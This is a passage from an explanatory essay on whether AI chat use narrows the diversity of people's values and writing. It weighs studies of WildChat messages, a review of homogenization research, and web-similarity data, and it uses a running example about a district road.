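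The longer trend is mixed too. Over the year, value-laden messages became less diverse in GPT-4 conversations and more diverse in GPT-3.5 conversations. If using AI steadily narrowed people's concerns, diversity should have fallen in both.

### Other explanations for the drops

The site may have had different users after an update. The analysis of individual users addresses this by comparing each user before and after the update, but the drops are less certain in that analysis. It also covers only the heaviest users, who may have kept using the site because it suited their particular interests.

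Qiu and colleagues suggest that the same users may have brought different tasks to GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5, which would change the mix of topics for each model. They doubt that this explains the large differences in value-laden concepts. GPT-4 was also missing from the site for four months, but they controlled for that gap in most of the individual analyses.

Although the researchers measured only users' messages, a new version's style could still affect how diverse those messages were. Suppose the old version gave a short answer about the valley road, and visitors followed up with questions about the weather, the farms and the detour. If the new version covers all of that in its first answer, visitors stop asking those questions, and their messages become less diverse on the day of the switch even though their beliefs haven't changed.

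For lock-in to explain the drops, each new version must have learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced, and its answers must then have narrowed what users think about. The researchers did not observe the training data, so they can't tell whether this process or some other difference between the versions caused the drops. They call the evidence early-stage and write that they aren't yet certain of the cause.

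### Less variety is not the same as a larger majority

Suppose 80% of the district calls the road safe. The probability that two random people disagree is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If the majority grows to 90%, this probability falls to 18%. It is also 18% if only 10% still call the road safe. This measure of diversity is therefore the same whether the town or the farmers win almost everyone over.

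The concepts people mention are an even less direct measure of their beliefs. A person who writes that abortion should be legal and a person who writes that it should be a crime both mention abortion and the law. If everyone stopped asking about the swimming pool and asked only about the road, conceptual diversity would fall even if no one changed their opinion. To detect amplification in chat logs, researchers would need each user's position on a question and the majority's share before and after.

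### Other evidence of growing similarity

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews research on whether AI makes people's language, perspectives and reasoning more alike. The field evidence is strongest for language. Sourati and others had earlier found that writing styles on Reddit and in scientific writing had become less varied, and that AI use makes it harder to infer an author's personality or background from the text.

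For college admissions, the review cites a comparison in which AI-written essays varied less within groups and most resembled those of affluent applicants, a privileged group but not necessarily the largest one. Its evidence on perspectives and reasoning comes mainly from tests of models and short experiments with people, such as those on opinionated writing assistants. According to the review, studies that follow people over time are still missing.

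Dolezal and colleagues tested this more broadly, using 33 monthly samples of new websites. Average similarity in meaning between pairs of sites (where 1 means identical) was 0.070 for sites with AI text and 0.053 for the others. That is a third higher, but both figures are low. In months with more AI text, sites as a whole were also more alike (correlation 0.47). AI sites may resemble each other partly because people use AI for certain kinds of pages, such as advertising. The monthly correlation also doesn't establish that AI text made sites more alike, because two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither causes the other.

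The same study found no significant link between AI text and uniform writing style, although 83% of the Americans surveyed believed there was one. It also found no significant link with factual errors. The correlation for style was 0.24, but with 33 months of data it would have to reach about 0.34 to be significant. A modest effect on style is therefore still possible, and the result doesn't contradict the findings from Reddit, where researchers compared writing within one community.

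### The return from beliefs to the next model

No field study has yet measured whether beliefs that people take from one version of an AI change the answers of the next. Counts of AI text measure how much of it reaches the web, but not which beliefs came from an AI or whether a developer trained on them. WildChat records what users wrote before and after an update, but not their positions or the new version's training data. In the district, a researcher could count the travel posts that an AI wrote and survey the farmers who use it, but neither would show whether the answers people got from the last version made the next version more likely to answer that the road is safe.
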